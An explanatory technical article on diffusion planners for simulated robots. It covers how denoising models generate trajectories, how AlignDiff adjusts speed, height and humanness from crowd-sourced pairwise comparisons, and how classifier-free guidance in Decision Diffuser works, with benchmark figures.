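# Diffusion Planners and Policies That Adjust an Agent's Behavior to Human-Judged Attributes Without Retraining

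## What a diffusion planner is and what customizing behavior means

A diffusion planner is a generative model that produces a whole sequence of movements for a robot or simulated agent at once. It starts from random numbers and removes noise until a plausible sequence remains, using what it has learned from recorded behavior. At run time, users can also ask for a plan that earns a high reward, respects a constraint, or has a quality that people recognize on sight, such as being fast or human-like.

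In *AlignDiff*, for example, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, for 800 time steps and changed the requested speed and torso height at steps 200, 400 and 600. On a scale where 0 is the slowest movement in the recordings and 1 the fastest, the speed target went from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.3875. The torso-height target went from 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.35. A person requested the speed changes in ordinary English ("Please move faster"), and a lookup step turned each sentence into a new number. The robot sped up and slowed down, and raised and lowered its torso, without any change to the network's weights. In separate clips with the torso-height target at 0.1, the robot moves close to the ground, almost kneeling.

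The obvious alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward that gives each moment of behavior a number, then trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. Dong and colleagues see two obstacles to this, which they call abstractness and mutability. Abstractness means that an attribute like "human-like" is hard to express as a reward. A script can read speed from the physics engine, and the researchers used scripts to label speed and torso height, but they had no such script for humanness and had to ask people. Humanness is hard to score partly because it belongs to a gait and hardly shows in a single pose. At a humanness setting of 0.5, the Walker relies on one leg, like a person with an injured right leg, and a formula that scores one instant at a time would have a hard time catching that.

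Mutability means that people differ from each other and change their minds. An agent trained on one reward learns one behavior. To collect their Walker recordings, Dong and colleagues trained 32 separate agents on rewards with randomly chosen target speeds and heights, which gives some idea of how much training it would take to run it again for every request. Keeping the trained agents and switching between them doesn't solve the problem either, as the researchers found that these agents behaved erratically outside their own style of motion.

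### Data, dynamics and return

A diffusion planner learns from an offline dataset, which consists of recordings collected beforehand, and it cannot try new actions during training. At each time step $t$, a recording holds a state $s_t$ (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and velocities of its joints) and an action $a_t$ (the torques its motors apply). The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states over a fixed number of time steps, with or without the actions between them. If the task has a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. The Walker dataset has 3.2 million time steps, and the planner does not use rewards.

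An older way to plan from such data is to train a network to imitate $f$ and then let an optimizer search for the actions with the highest predicted return. But a powerful optimizer often finds plans that score well because the network's errors inflate their predicted return. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser to address this problem. Diffuser builds the optimizer into the model, so that sampling from the model is almost the same as planning.

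### Generating a trajectory by removing noise

Diffuser takes its machinery from image generation, in the form that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave it. Training begins by spoiling the data. Take a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, pick a noise level $i$ between 1 and $N$ at random, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix them:

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$$

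Superscripts indicate noise levels, and subscripts indicate time steps in the motion. The designer fixes the schedule $\bar\alpha_i$ in advance, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $i$ increases. When $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.25, for example, the recording is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. At level $N$, almost nothing remains except noise.

A network called the noise predictor, $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the mixture and the level and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

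$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2\right]$$

and that is the entire objective. No network can tell from the mixture exactly which noise went in. The output with the lowest expected error is the average of all the noises that could have produced the mixture, weighted by how probable each is given the data. Information about which trajectories are common enters the weights through that average.

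Generation runs the other way. Start from pure noise $\tau^N$, subtract a fraction of the predicted noise, rescale, add a smaller dose of fresh noise, and repeat one level down. With $\alpha_i = \bar\alpha_i/\bar\alpha_{i-1}$, one step is

$$\tau^{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(\tau^i - \frac{1-\alpha_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\right) + \sigma_i z$$

where $z$ is the fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_i$ sets its size. The last step adds none.

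There is a second way to read the noise predictor, and steering methods depend on it. Write $p_i$ for the probability density of trajectories at noise level $i$. The score is the gradient $\nabla \log p_i(\tau^i)$, an arrow that gives the direction in which a small change to the trajectory raises its log-probability fastest. The predicted noise is this arrow reversed and rescaled:

$$\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i) \approx -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\nabla \log p_i(\tau^i)$$

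Subtracting the predicted noise moves a trajectory along the score, the gradient of the log density, toward what the data make likely. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song et al., 2020) showed that the score is the only information about the data needed to run the noising process backwards. The score is also much easier to learn than the density itself, because the constant that makes the density sum to one disappears when one takes the gradient of the log density (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Steering a planner means adding a second vector to the score at each step.

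The drawback is speed. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels, and each level costs a pass through the network that has to wait for the one before. A robot that replans at every step cannot afford this. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a way to skip levels without retraining, now known as DDIM. Solve the mixing formula for the clean trajectory, using the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

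$$\hat\tau^0 = \frac{\tau^i - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

Then mix the same predicted noise back in at any lower level $j$, which may lie many levels down:

$$\tau^j = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_j}\,\hat\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_j}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)$$

DDIM, the version that adds no fresh noise, is valid because the training objective depends only on how each noise level relates to the clean data, not on the path between levels. On images, Song and colleagues got good samples 10 to 50 times faster. *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wolf, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DDIM as the dominant sampler for robot manipulation, and flow matching, which learns the velocity from noise to data directly, as a newer alternative.

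AlignDiff trains with 200 noise levels but uses only 10 of them to plan for the Walker, which takes 0.286 seconds per action. Using 5 halves the time and barely changes how well the behavior matches the request, but using 3 makes the match noticeably worse. Planning is still slower than real time. The clips that Dong and colleagues showed to human judges play 100 time steps in about three seconds, and planning those steps with 10 noise levels would take nearly half a minute.

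### From generating to planning

Diffuser represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step. Each column holds a state and the action taken in it. The model denoises all columns together instead of predicting them in temporal order because, as Janner and colleagues point out, the right first move can depend on the last state, such as when the agent must end up at a certain place.

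1. Observe the current state and fill the array with noise.
2. Denoise step by step, and after each step overwrite the first state in the array with the observed one. The model then has to fill in a continuation that fits it, much as an image model fills in the missing part of a photograph.
3. Execute the first action of the finished plan.
4. Throw the rest away, observe the new state, and start again.

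For locomotion, the array covers 32 time steps and denoising takes 20 steps. Replanning corrects for drift between the plan and the body's movement, and it allows the instructions to change from one plan to the next. It also wastes computation. Janner and colleagues reduce this waste by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On one walking task, this let them use a tenth of the usual denoising steps while reducing performance only slightly.

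A single denoising step in Diffuser uses only neighboring time steps, so it can enforce only local consistency. Repeating the step many times makes the whole plan coherent. As a result, the model can join pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by switching from one path to another where they crossed. Customization relies on this ability because a requested combination of qualities may never have occurred in a single recording.

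The model of plausible behavior, $p_\theta(\tau)$, contains nothing about the task. Janner and colleagues bring the task in at run time through a separate function $h(\tau)$, and sample from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

so that a plan must be both plausible and wanted. Their maze experiments show what the separation buys. They fixed the goal as well as the start, let the model fill in the path between, and averaged 119.5 over three mazes, on a scale where anything above 100 beats a reference expert. They then moved the goal to a random place in each episode. The same model, with the same weights, averaged 129.4. The strongest competing method, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm called IQL, averaged 47.0 with a fixed goal and 16.9 with random ones, even in a version trained to accept goals. The test is somewhat kind to Diffuser, because the recordings came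 from a controller that traveled between randomly selected locations, and so the new goals were of a familiar sort.

When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as a plain dynamics model in a conventional trajectory optimizer, the combination did no better than random, so better prediction does not explain Diffuser's performance as a planner.

### Planners, policies, and where the actions come from

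A diffusion policy uses the same denoising procedure to generate the next action, or a short sequence of actions, from the current observation, without predicting the states that will follow. Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Planning*, distinguish Diffuser, which models trajectories, from Diffusion-QL, which uses a diffusion model to represent a policy. Researchers don't always keep the two categories separate, though. The same review of planning also covers Diffusion Policy, a well-known method for controlling robots from camera images, and Wolf and colleagues cite that work as an example of trajectory planning.

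The difference between a diffusion planner and a diffusion policy matters for customization because attributes such as stride length and humanness show up only over many time steps. A planner generates about a second of motion before the agent moves, so another model can measure the attribute in the plan and reject plans that lack it. A policy generates a few actions and no future states, so there is less to measure.

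Some planners, such as Diffuser, generate actions as well as states. Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, generates only states. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, then infers the action that leads from each state to the next, $a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})$. This network can be trained on individual transitions, without long trajectories. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) summarizes the comparison and reports that the split helps when the dynamics are deterministic, but that its advantage over Diffuser fades as randomness grows. This makes sense because the action is harder to infer from two states when transitions are noisy. Another risk is that the inverse dynamics model returns an action for any two states, even if no action could connect them.

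AlignDiff measures attributes on states alone. Its published planning algorithm extracts the action from the chosen plan without specifying how, which is compatible with either design.

### What "zero-shot" covers

Zero-shot customization means meeting a new request at run time without further training. The model learns the attributes once, beforehand. The Walker has five: speed, torso height, stride length, left-right leg preference and humanness. People compare pairs of clips on each attribute, a network converts the comparisons into scores between 0 and 1, and the diffusion model trains on trajectories labeled with those scores. A request then consists of a target strength for each attribute and a mask that marks which ones matter. The planner can take a request such as "speed 0.75, torso height 0.4, ignore the rest" as input even if nobody asked for that combination during training.

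Diffuser's diffusion model trains without rewards, so it doesn't need retraining when the reward changes. For locomotion, however, Janner and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict return, and its gradient steers the denoising. A new reward handled this way requires training another such network. New goals in a maze need no further training, and neither do rewards that someone can write as a differentiable formula. The planner in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) takes such a formula and any constraints at run time, samples several plans, and keeps the one that scores best.

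Dong and colleagues also apply the word to whole tasks. They put the Walker, trained only on locomotion recordings, in front of gaps and obstacles, and it got past them while a person adjusted its speed, torso height and stride. The task was new to the model, but every request was for an attribute it had trained on, and the person decided when it should crouch. A request for an attribute outside the five, such as "walk more gracefully", would need new comparisons from people, a new model of attribute strength, and more training for the planner.

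## Measuring attributes from human comparisons

A request for "speed 0.75" makes sense only if there is a scale that defines 0.75. People can usually tell which of two clips looks more human, even though no script can measure humanness, and researchers have learned to build scales from such comparisons.

### Asking a robot for more or less

AlignDiff builds on the approach in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022). That work started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two clips and a network learns a reward from many such picks. Each pick carries very little information. Someone who wants a household robot to be quiet at night can be much more specific and ask for softer, shorter steps. So Guan and colleagues let the user name an attribute and ask for more or less of it. They tried nine attributes in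 four simulated settings, including the step size and softness of a two-legged walker and how sharply a car changes lanes.

In the version closest to AlignDiff, the engineers who build the agent first rank clips by each attribute. About 200 ranked clips were enough to learn two attributes. A network $f$ learns to score single states, and the strength of attribute $\alpha$ in a trajectory is the sum of these scores:

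$$\zeta(\tau,\alpha)=\sum_{s\in\tau} f(s, e_\alpha)$$

where $e_\alpha$ is a code that identifies the attribute. A separate reward network then learns to give more reward to trajectories whose strengths lie close to a target. This stage needs no further help from people. The training program draws three clips from the dataset, uses the strengths of one as the target, and marks whichever of the other two lies closer to it as the preferred clip.

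The agent first shows behavior for a target halfway between the lowest and highest scores in the dataset. The user asks for more or less instead of typing a number, and the program halves the remaining interval after each answer. Guan and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, with target behaviors that were not in the dataset. In successful trials, their methods needed 2.5 to 12 answers on average, depending on the setting and the variant. Learning only from which behavior the user picked took 85 to 162 answers in three settings, and in the fourth, a simulated snake, it succeeded in one of 20 trials.

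A program simulated the user in all these trials. It judged softness by how fast the feet moved and landed. The results therefore measure how quickly the search converges when "softer" has one fixed meaning, but real users may not agree on what it means.

Engineers collect the labels once and later users share them, which Guan (2023) presents as a difference from ordinary RLHF in a plain-language summary also titled *Relative Behavioral Attributes*. But each answer a user gives moves the target and changes the reward, so the agent needs a policy that does well on the new reward. According to Dong and colleagues, the released code avoids training a new policy by searching among the policies that produced the dataset. This can work only if one of those policies already does what the user wants.

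Failures clustered near the extremes. In one, raising the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not produce a larger step, and the search got stuck. Guan and colleagues traced the problem to the reward network. The attribute scores themselves rose along with hand-coded measurements, even at the extremes. AlignDiff also scores attributes, but it replaces the reward and the policy with a planner that takes the attribute strengths as input.

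### Scores for whole trajectories

In AlignDiff, workers watch two clips side by side and answer "left", "equal" or "right" separately for each attribute, so a worker can choose the left clip for speed and the right one for humanness. The answer for attribute $i$ becomes $y_i$, which is (1, 0) for left, (0, 1) for right and (0.5, 0.5) for equal.

Summing the scores of individual states works for torso height, which shows in every frame, but it can miss a limp. Guan and colleagues stacked five consecutive states into one to capture the unsteadiness of a simulated arm, which a single state would not show. Sums also grow with the length of the clip. Dong and colleagues therefore score the trajectory as a whole. Their attribute strength model is a transformer encoder, a network in which each time step's representation can draw on all the others. It receives the states and one extra learned vector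 that belongs to no time step. The output at that vector's position gathers information from the entire clip, and a final linear layer turns it into one raw score per attribute.

The link between raw scores and human answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Write $z_i(\tau)$ for the raw score of trajectory $\tau$ on attribute $i$. The probability that a person finds the attribute stronger in $\tau_1$ than in $\tau_2$ is

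$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i(\tau_1)}}{e^{z_i(\tau_1)}+e^{z_i(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_i(\tau_1)-z_i(\tau_2))}}$$

If the left clip scores 1.2 on speed and the right clip 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability of the answer "left" is 73%. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\sum_i \left[\,y_i(1)\log P_i + y_i(2)\log(1-P_i)\,\right]$$

For this pair, the answer "left" adds 0.31 to the loss and "right" adds 1.31, so training changes the scores more when the answer contradicts them. "Equal" adds 0.81. The loss for an "equal" answer is lowest, at 0.69, when the network gives both clips the same score, so these answers move the two scores closer together.

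The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, and a raw score has no natural zero. The size of the difference depends on how consistently people answer. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%. If every worker agrees about which clip is faster, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the limits of the network and its training (3,000 updates) keep the gap finite. A large gap in speed scores therefore means that people rarely disagree about which clip is faster, but it can't be converted into meters per second.

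Dong and colleagues train three of these networks and average their outputs, which evens out errors that the three don't share.

### From raw scores to strengths

Users need a range they can aim at. For each attribute, Dong and colleagues find the lowest and highest raw scores in the dataset and rescale everything between them. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for human feedback from a partly overlapping team, write out the formula for this step, known as min-max scaling:

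$$v = \frac{z - z_{\min}}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}}$$

If raw scores range from −3 to 5, a score of 1 becomes (1 + 3)/8 = 0.5. However, the lowest and highest scores in the dataset set the whole scale. If the dataset also contained a single outlier with a score of 13, the same score of 1 would become (1 + 3)/16 = 0.25, and the clip that scored 5 would fall from 1 to 0.5. A user who asked for 0.5 would then get what used to be the maximum, and almost no clips would have scores between 0.5 and 1 to support targets in that range.

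Ranks are less sensitive to outliers, because one extreme value barely changes the ranks of the other examples. *AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which controls qualities such as brightness and realism in generated images, converts raw values to (rank − 0.5)/$n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. But it first divides the raw range into ten bins of equal width and resamples the images until every non-empty bin holds the same number, which restores some of the outlier's influence. In the example above, four bins would stay empty, the outlier would fill one of the remaining six, and the score of 1 would land near 0.42. Ranks also discard the spacing between scores, so clips that people can't tell apart end up as far apart as clips that look plainly different.

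On AlignDiff's scale, a strength of 0.5 is the midpoint between the lowest and highest raw scores in one dataset. A Walker at speed 0.5 need not move at half its top speed or faster than half the recordings. The same change in strength can also be easier to see for one attribute than for another. If an attribute's raw scores span a range of 8, moving from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the raw score by 2, and 88% of answers should favor the behavior with the higher score. If they span a range of 16, the same move raises the raw score by 4, and 98% of answers should favor it. The order of strengths is more dependable than their spacing. Within one dataset and one attribute, a higher strength should look stronger to most people, as long as the model is accurate.

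Leg preference is a special case because its midpoint has an intended meaning. Dong and colleagues describe a middle value as normal walking with both legs, and in their clips the Walker does alternate its legs at 0.5. Min-max scaling guarantees this only if the most extreme left-leg clip is as far from normal walking as the most extreme right-leg clip. If normal walking had a raw score of 0 and the extremes were −2 and 6, normal walking would have a strength of 0.25. On the humanness scale, "moderately human-like" is a poor description of 0.5, because the Walker limps at that setting. The Humanoid, a simulated three-dimensional body, moves on a single leg at 0.5 and collapses and convulses at 0.1.

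Once the scale is set, the strength model labels the planner's training data. Dong and colleagues cut the recordings into windows as long as the plans and label each window with its strength on every attribute. For the Walker, 3.2 million time steps yield 100,000 windows of 32 steps, with labels that all derive from human comparisons of 4,000 pairs of clips. The planner trains on these labels, never directly on the human answers. The windows are shorter than the clips people judged, which had 100 steps and lasted three seconds. A 32-step window lasts about a second, which is little time for a limp to show, and the accuracy figures below come from the longer clips.

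### What the workers agreed on

Dong and colleagues hired 100 crowd workers, who each labeled 120 pairs of clips. This gave 4,000 labels for each of three environments, the Walker, the Humanoid and the Hopper. The Hopper, a one-legged robot, had only two attributes, speed and jump height. Every attribute came with a written definition. Stride length, for instance, was the greatest distance between the robot's feet.

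To test the strength model, Dong and colleagues set aside 800 of the Walker labels and trained the model on the remaining 3,200, then on 1,600 and 800 of them. No two workers had judged the same pair, so to measure agreement between people, three of the original workers judged the same 100 new pairs. The agreement columns give the share of pairs on which all three gave the same answer.

| Attribute | Accuracy, 3,200 labels | Accuracy, 1,600 labels | Accuracy, 800 labels | All three agree | All three agree, "equal" excluded |
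|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 92.48% | 91.09% | 91.80% | 84% | 99% |
| Torso height | 92.68% | 90.54% | 91.41% | 77% | 91% |
| Stride length | 83.01% | 83.22% | 82.81% | 81% | 93% |
| Leg preference | 82.42% | 81.32% | 82.62% | 79% | 97% |
| Humanness | 87.60% | 84.22% | 79.30% | 72% | 86% |

For four of the attributes, training on a quarter of the labels gives nearly the same accuracy as training on all of them. For humanness, accuracy drops from 87.60% to 79.30%. With 800 test pairs, chance can move a figure by about two points, so the small differences elsewhere in the table are not meaningful, but a drop of eight points is unlikely to be due to chance. All the accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Dong and colleagues report the best value each model reached on the test pairs during training.

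Stride length and leg preference stay near 83% no matter how many labels the model gets, so something other than the amount of data limits them. The instructions given to workers may be partly responsible. For leg preference, workers had to choose "equal" if the robot walks normally on both legs. That rule describes only one of the two clips being compared, so it is unclear what to answer when one robot walks normally and the other drags a leg.

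Most of the disagreement about speed is over whether a difference is visible at all. Dong and colleagues also checked the original workers' answers against the physics engine. The answers matched it on 85.55% of pairs for speed and 84.25% for torso height. With "equal" answers excluded, the figures rose to 96.96% and 98.16%, so workers who saw a difference almost always got its direction right. If every "equal" answer counted as a mismatch, workers gave that answer for roughly one pair in eight.

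Even with "equal" answers excluded, the three workers disagreed about which robot moved more like a person in 14% of pairs, compared with 1% for speed. With only three people and 100 pairs, the five-point gap between humanness and torso height in overall agreement could easily be chance. Unanimity is also a strict test. If all three workers agree on 86% of two-way choices, any two of them agree on about 91%, and the model's 87.60% isn't far below that.

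### Whose idea of "human"

The strength model gives each clip a single humanness score, fitted to all the workers' answers. Suppose 70% of workers find a stiff, upright walk more human than a loose jog, and 30% firmly believe the opposite. The best-fitting gap between the two clips' scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all the workers favored the walk but were each only 70% sure. Bradley-Terry scores therefore can't distinguish disagreement from doubt, and in both cases the clip chosen more often gets the higher score.

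This matters for a system meant to serve people with different preferences. Users can choose how much humanness they want through the target and mask, but the crowd defines humanness. A user from the 30% who asks for 0.9 gets the other group's idea of human movement. Guan and colleagues let users label a new concept themselves, so a minority could in principle train its own version of humanness, though humanness is the attribute that degrades most when labels are scarce.

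The researchers required workers to mark a clip as weaker in humanness when the robot fell, shook or stood unsteadily. People also stumble and fall, so this rule was a choice, and it makes humanness partly a measure of stability. It probably helps explain why the Humanoid collapses at a humanness strength of 0.1. The same rule applied to stride length, although falling has nothing to do with the distance between the feet. Some clips with a low stride strength may therefore show a robot falling over, and a user who asks for short steps could get a similar plan.

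Screening the workers can add to the researchers' influence. Yuan and colleagues used nearly the same Walker instructions and recruited about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked in reinforcement learning or robotics. They showed workers five worked examples for each task, checked a sample of the answers against expert labels, and discarded work that fell below a threshold. In a trial on left turns in a driving simulator, the examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. The driving instructions ranked the criteria, with collisions above speed, so an expert could say which answer was right. The same filter applied to humanness would remove people who have a different idea of human movement, so the remaining agreement would partly result from the screening.

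There is some evidence that other people recognize large differences on the scale. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, not a diffusion planner, to train an agent on attribute feedback, then recorded it with humanness set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1. Five people who didn't know the settings all picked out the most human clip, and four also identified the least human one. The settings were too far apart to show whether people would notice the difference between 0.6 and 0.7.

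### Human labels and scripted labels

Scripted labels for speed and height cost almost nothing and contain no mistakes, but planners trained on them did worse than planners trained on human labels in two of three comparisons. Dong and colleagues trained planners on each kind of label, set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and asked people to put the three resulting clips in order. For the Walker, people got the order right 93.75% of the time when the planner had trained on human labels and 70.23% when it had trained on scripted ones. For the Hopper, the figures were 95.24% and 85.45%. For the Humanoid, they were practically the same (66.10% and 65.97%).

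Dong and colleagues suggest that human labels contain an intuition that scripts lack. The "equal" answers offer a more specific explanation, though nobody has tested it. A script that compares exact values picks a winner even when two clips differ very slightly, so the model is trained to give different scores to clips that look the same. Human ties train it to give such clips similar scores, which leaves more of the scale for differences that people can see, and people judged this test. Scripted labels come out slightly ahead when the attribute strength model is used for scoring instead, but that comparison can't show which kind of label is better, because each planner is scored by a strength model trained on its own kind of label.

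Yuan and colleagues compared crowd labels with scripted ones on a broader question, which of two clips is better overall. In each of five Atari games, agents trained on crowd labels had a higher average score, but the gap was wide only in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert. Across three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels and 63% with scripted ones. On simulated locomotion, the outcome depended on the learning algorithm. With the simpler of two reward networks, IQL averaged 73.3 with crowd labels and 73.7 with scripted ones, while TD3BC averaged 51.9 with crowd labels and 74.8 with scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues think that scripted labels are shortsighted, while people judge the clip as a whole. The TD3BC result suggests that noise in human answers can also do a lot of damage.

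Chen and colleagues measure their more abstract attributes without human judgments or physics. For realism, they use CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a common space, and check how much closer an image lies to a description of a real photograph than to a description of a cartoon. This requires no new labels, but it still leaves the question of whose standard applies, because the standard now comes from the two descriptions and whatever CLIP learned in training. For a gait, the measure would also have to account for movement over time, which a single image does not show.

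## Conditioning a planner on return, constraints and skills

A diffusion planner can learn from any label attached to a recorded trajectory, and many labels don't require human judgment. A program can add up a trajectory's rewards, check whether it satisfied a constraint, or note which skill it demonstrates. Decision Diffuser, the planner in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, can take all three kinds of label. Ajay and colleagues published its results in 2022 and 2023, and newer planners have since surpassed some of them.

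### Training with and without the label

Decision Diffuser denoises a sequence of states and infers the actions with an inverse dynamics model. Ajay and colleagues chose this design partly because motor torques change abruptly between time steps, which makes them hard to predict. They tested the design on a simulated arm that pushes a cube to a target. When the actions were smooth changes in the gripper's position, a version that also generated actions succeeded about as often as Decision Diffuser (87.3% against 87.8%). When the actions were joint torques, that version succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for Decision Diffuser.

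Each training trajectory has a label $y$. For return, $y$ is the trajectory's return rescaled to between 0 and 1. For a constraint or a skill, $y$ is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which constraint the trajectory satisfied or which skill it shows. A small network turns $y$ into 128 numbers that feed into every block of the noise predictor, which becomes $\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y, i)$.

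In a randomly chosen quarter of the training examples, the program sets the label's 128 numbers to zero, giving a blank label, $\varnothing$. The same network therefore learns to predict the noise both with and without the label, and guidance requires both predictions.

At run time, the planner keeps the last 20 observed states and denoises in 100 steps, overwriting the start of the array with those states at each step. Planning one action took 1.26 seconds. Starting from a partly noised copy of the previous plan reduced this to 0.48 seconds with no loss of performance, and to 0.06 seconds with a loss of less than 20%.

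Decision Diffuser also uses low-temperature sampling, which adds less fresh noise than the standard sampler. It halves the variance of the noise to keep plans closer to the most probable ones. On one Hopper dataset, it scored 111.8 with half the usual variance, 107.1 with the full variance and 104.3 with no fresh noise.

### Classifier-free guidance

A planner that uses only the conditioned prediction generates plans typical of recordings with that label, including their mediocre parts. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced for images in 2021, pushes harder toward whatever sets those recordings apart. It follows from Bayes' rule. At noise level $i$,

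$$p_i(y\mid\tau^i)=\frac{p_i(\tau^i\mid y)\,p(y)}{p_i(\tau^i)}$$

Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the trajectory. The term $p(y)$ drops out because it doesn't depend on the trajectory:

$$\nabla\log p_i(y\mid\tau^i)=\nabla\log p_i(\tau^i\mid y)-\nabla\log p_i(\tau^i)$$

The left side is the direction in which a small change makes the label more probable. Classifier guidance gets this direction from a separately trained network. The right side requires only the conditioned and unconditioned scores, and the noise predictor already supplies both. Guidance adds $\omega$ times this difference to the unconditioned score. Since predicted noise is the score reversed and rescaled, the same rule applies to the noise predictions:

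$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,\varnothing,i)+\omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,y,i)-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,\varnothing,i)\right]$$

The planner ignores the label when $\omega=0$ and uses the conditioned prediction unchanged when $\omega=1$. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the conditioned and unconditioned predictions. Ajay and colleagues used values from 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the task.

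Other work writes the same calculation with a different guidance scale, $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,y,i)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,\varnothing,i)$$

Collecting terms gives $\omega=1+w$. A scale of $w=1.5$ is therefore the same as a weight of $\omega=2.5$, and Decision Diffuser's range corresponds to $w$ between 0.2 and 0.8. A guidance scale of 1 leaves the difference unchanged if it refers to $\omega$ but doubles it if it refers to $w$, so a reported scale is hard to interpret without its formula.

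Guidance can overshoot what the label describes. Suppose speeds in all the recordings follow a bell curve with mean 1.0, speeds in the recordings labeled "fast" follow a bell curve with mean 1.2, and both curves have standard deviation $s$. The scores at speed $x$ are $-(x-1.0)/s^2$ and $-(x-1.2)/s^2$, so their difference is $0.2/s^2$ at every speed. The guided score is

$$-\frac{x-1.0}{s^2}+\omega\,\frac{0.2}{s^2}=-\frac{x-(1.0+0.2\,\omega)}{s^2}$$

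which belongs to a bell curve with the same spread and mean $1.0+0.2\,\omega$. With $w=1.5$, the mean is $1.0+0.2\times2.5=1.5$. A user who asks for "fast" gets an average speed of 1.5, although the fast recordings average 1.2. If $s$ is 0.1, only about one fast recording in 740 reaches 1.5.

Real labels differ from this example in the tail. The probability that a trajectory counts as fast can't exceed 1, so a perfect model would stop pushing toward higher speeds once the label was certain. But a trained network's data includes few, if any, recordings at such speeds, and nothing in its training ensures that the push fades there. Large weights can also lead to plans that no robot can execute.

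### Asking for a high return

To get high returns, Ajay and colleagues set the label to 1. They tested the planner on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets on which a score of 100 matches a reference expert. Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 78.9 for the strongest competitor, a transformer-based planner, and 75.3 for Diffuser. On five of the nine, at least one competitor scored higher than Decision Diffuser, in one case by 16 points. On two kitchen tasks for a robot arm, Decision Diffuser averaged 61, ten points more than the best alternative.

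Classifier-free guidance doesn't explain all of Decision Diffuser's advantage over Diffuser. Ajay and colleagues tested a version of Diffuser that used this guidance but still generated both states and actions. On three Hopper datasets, switching to this version raised Diffuser's score from 107.6 to 111.3 on one and from 58.5 to 66.3 on another, but lowered it from 96.8 to 76.5 on the third. Decision Diffuser, which adds an inverse dynamics model, scored 111.8, 79.3 and 100.

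Later work further weakens the case for guidance. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. They confirmed that generating states alone works better on tasks with complex robots, though it makes little difference in simple mazes. Planning only every few time steps, which lets the planner look further ahead, helped in almost all cases. Transformers beat the convolutional network used in most earlier planners on eight of nine tasks.

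But their strongest planner, Diffusion Veteran, generates 50 plans without conditioning on return, estimates the return of each with a separate network, and follows the one with the highest estimate. In the kitchen it averaged 83.8, compared with 65.8 for Decision Diffuser. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, it averaged 83.2, compared with 3.0. The figures for Decision Diffuser come from earlier publications, and the two planners differ in several ways, so selection isn't the only possible cause of the gap. Lu and colleagues also ran a comparison on tasks with a robotic hand in which they changed only the sampling method. Selection averaged 69.5, classifier-free guidance 67.7, classifier guidance 62.0, and sampling with neither guidance nor selection 60.9.

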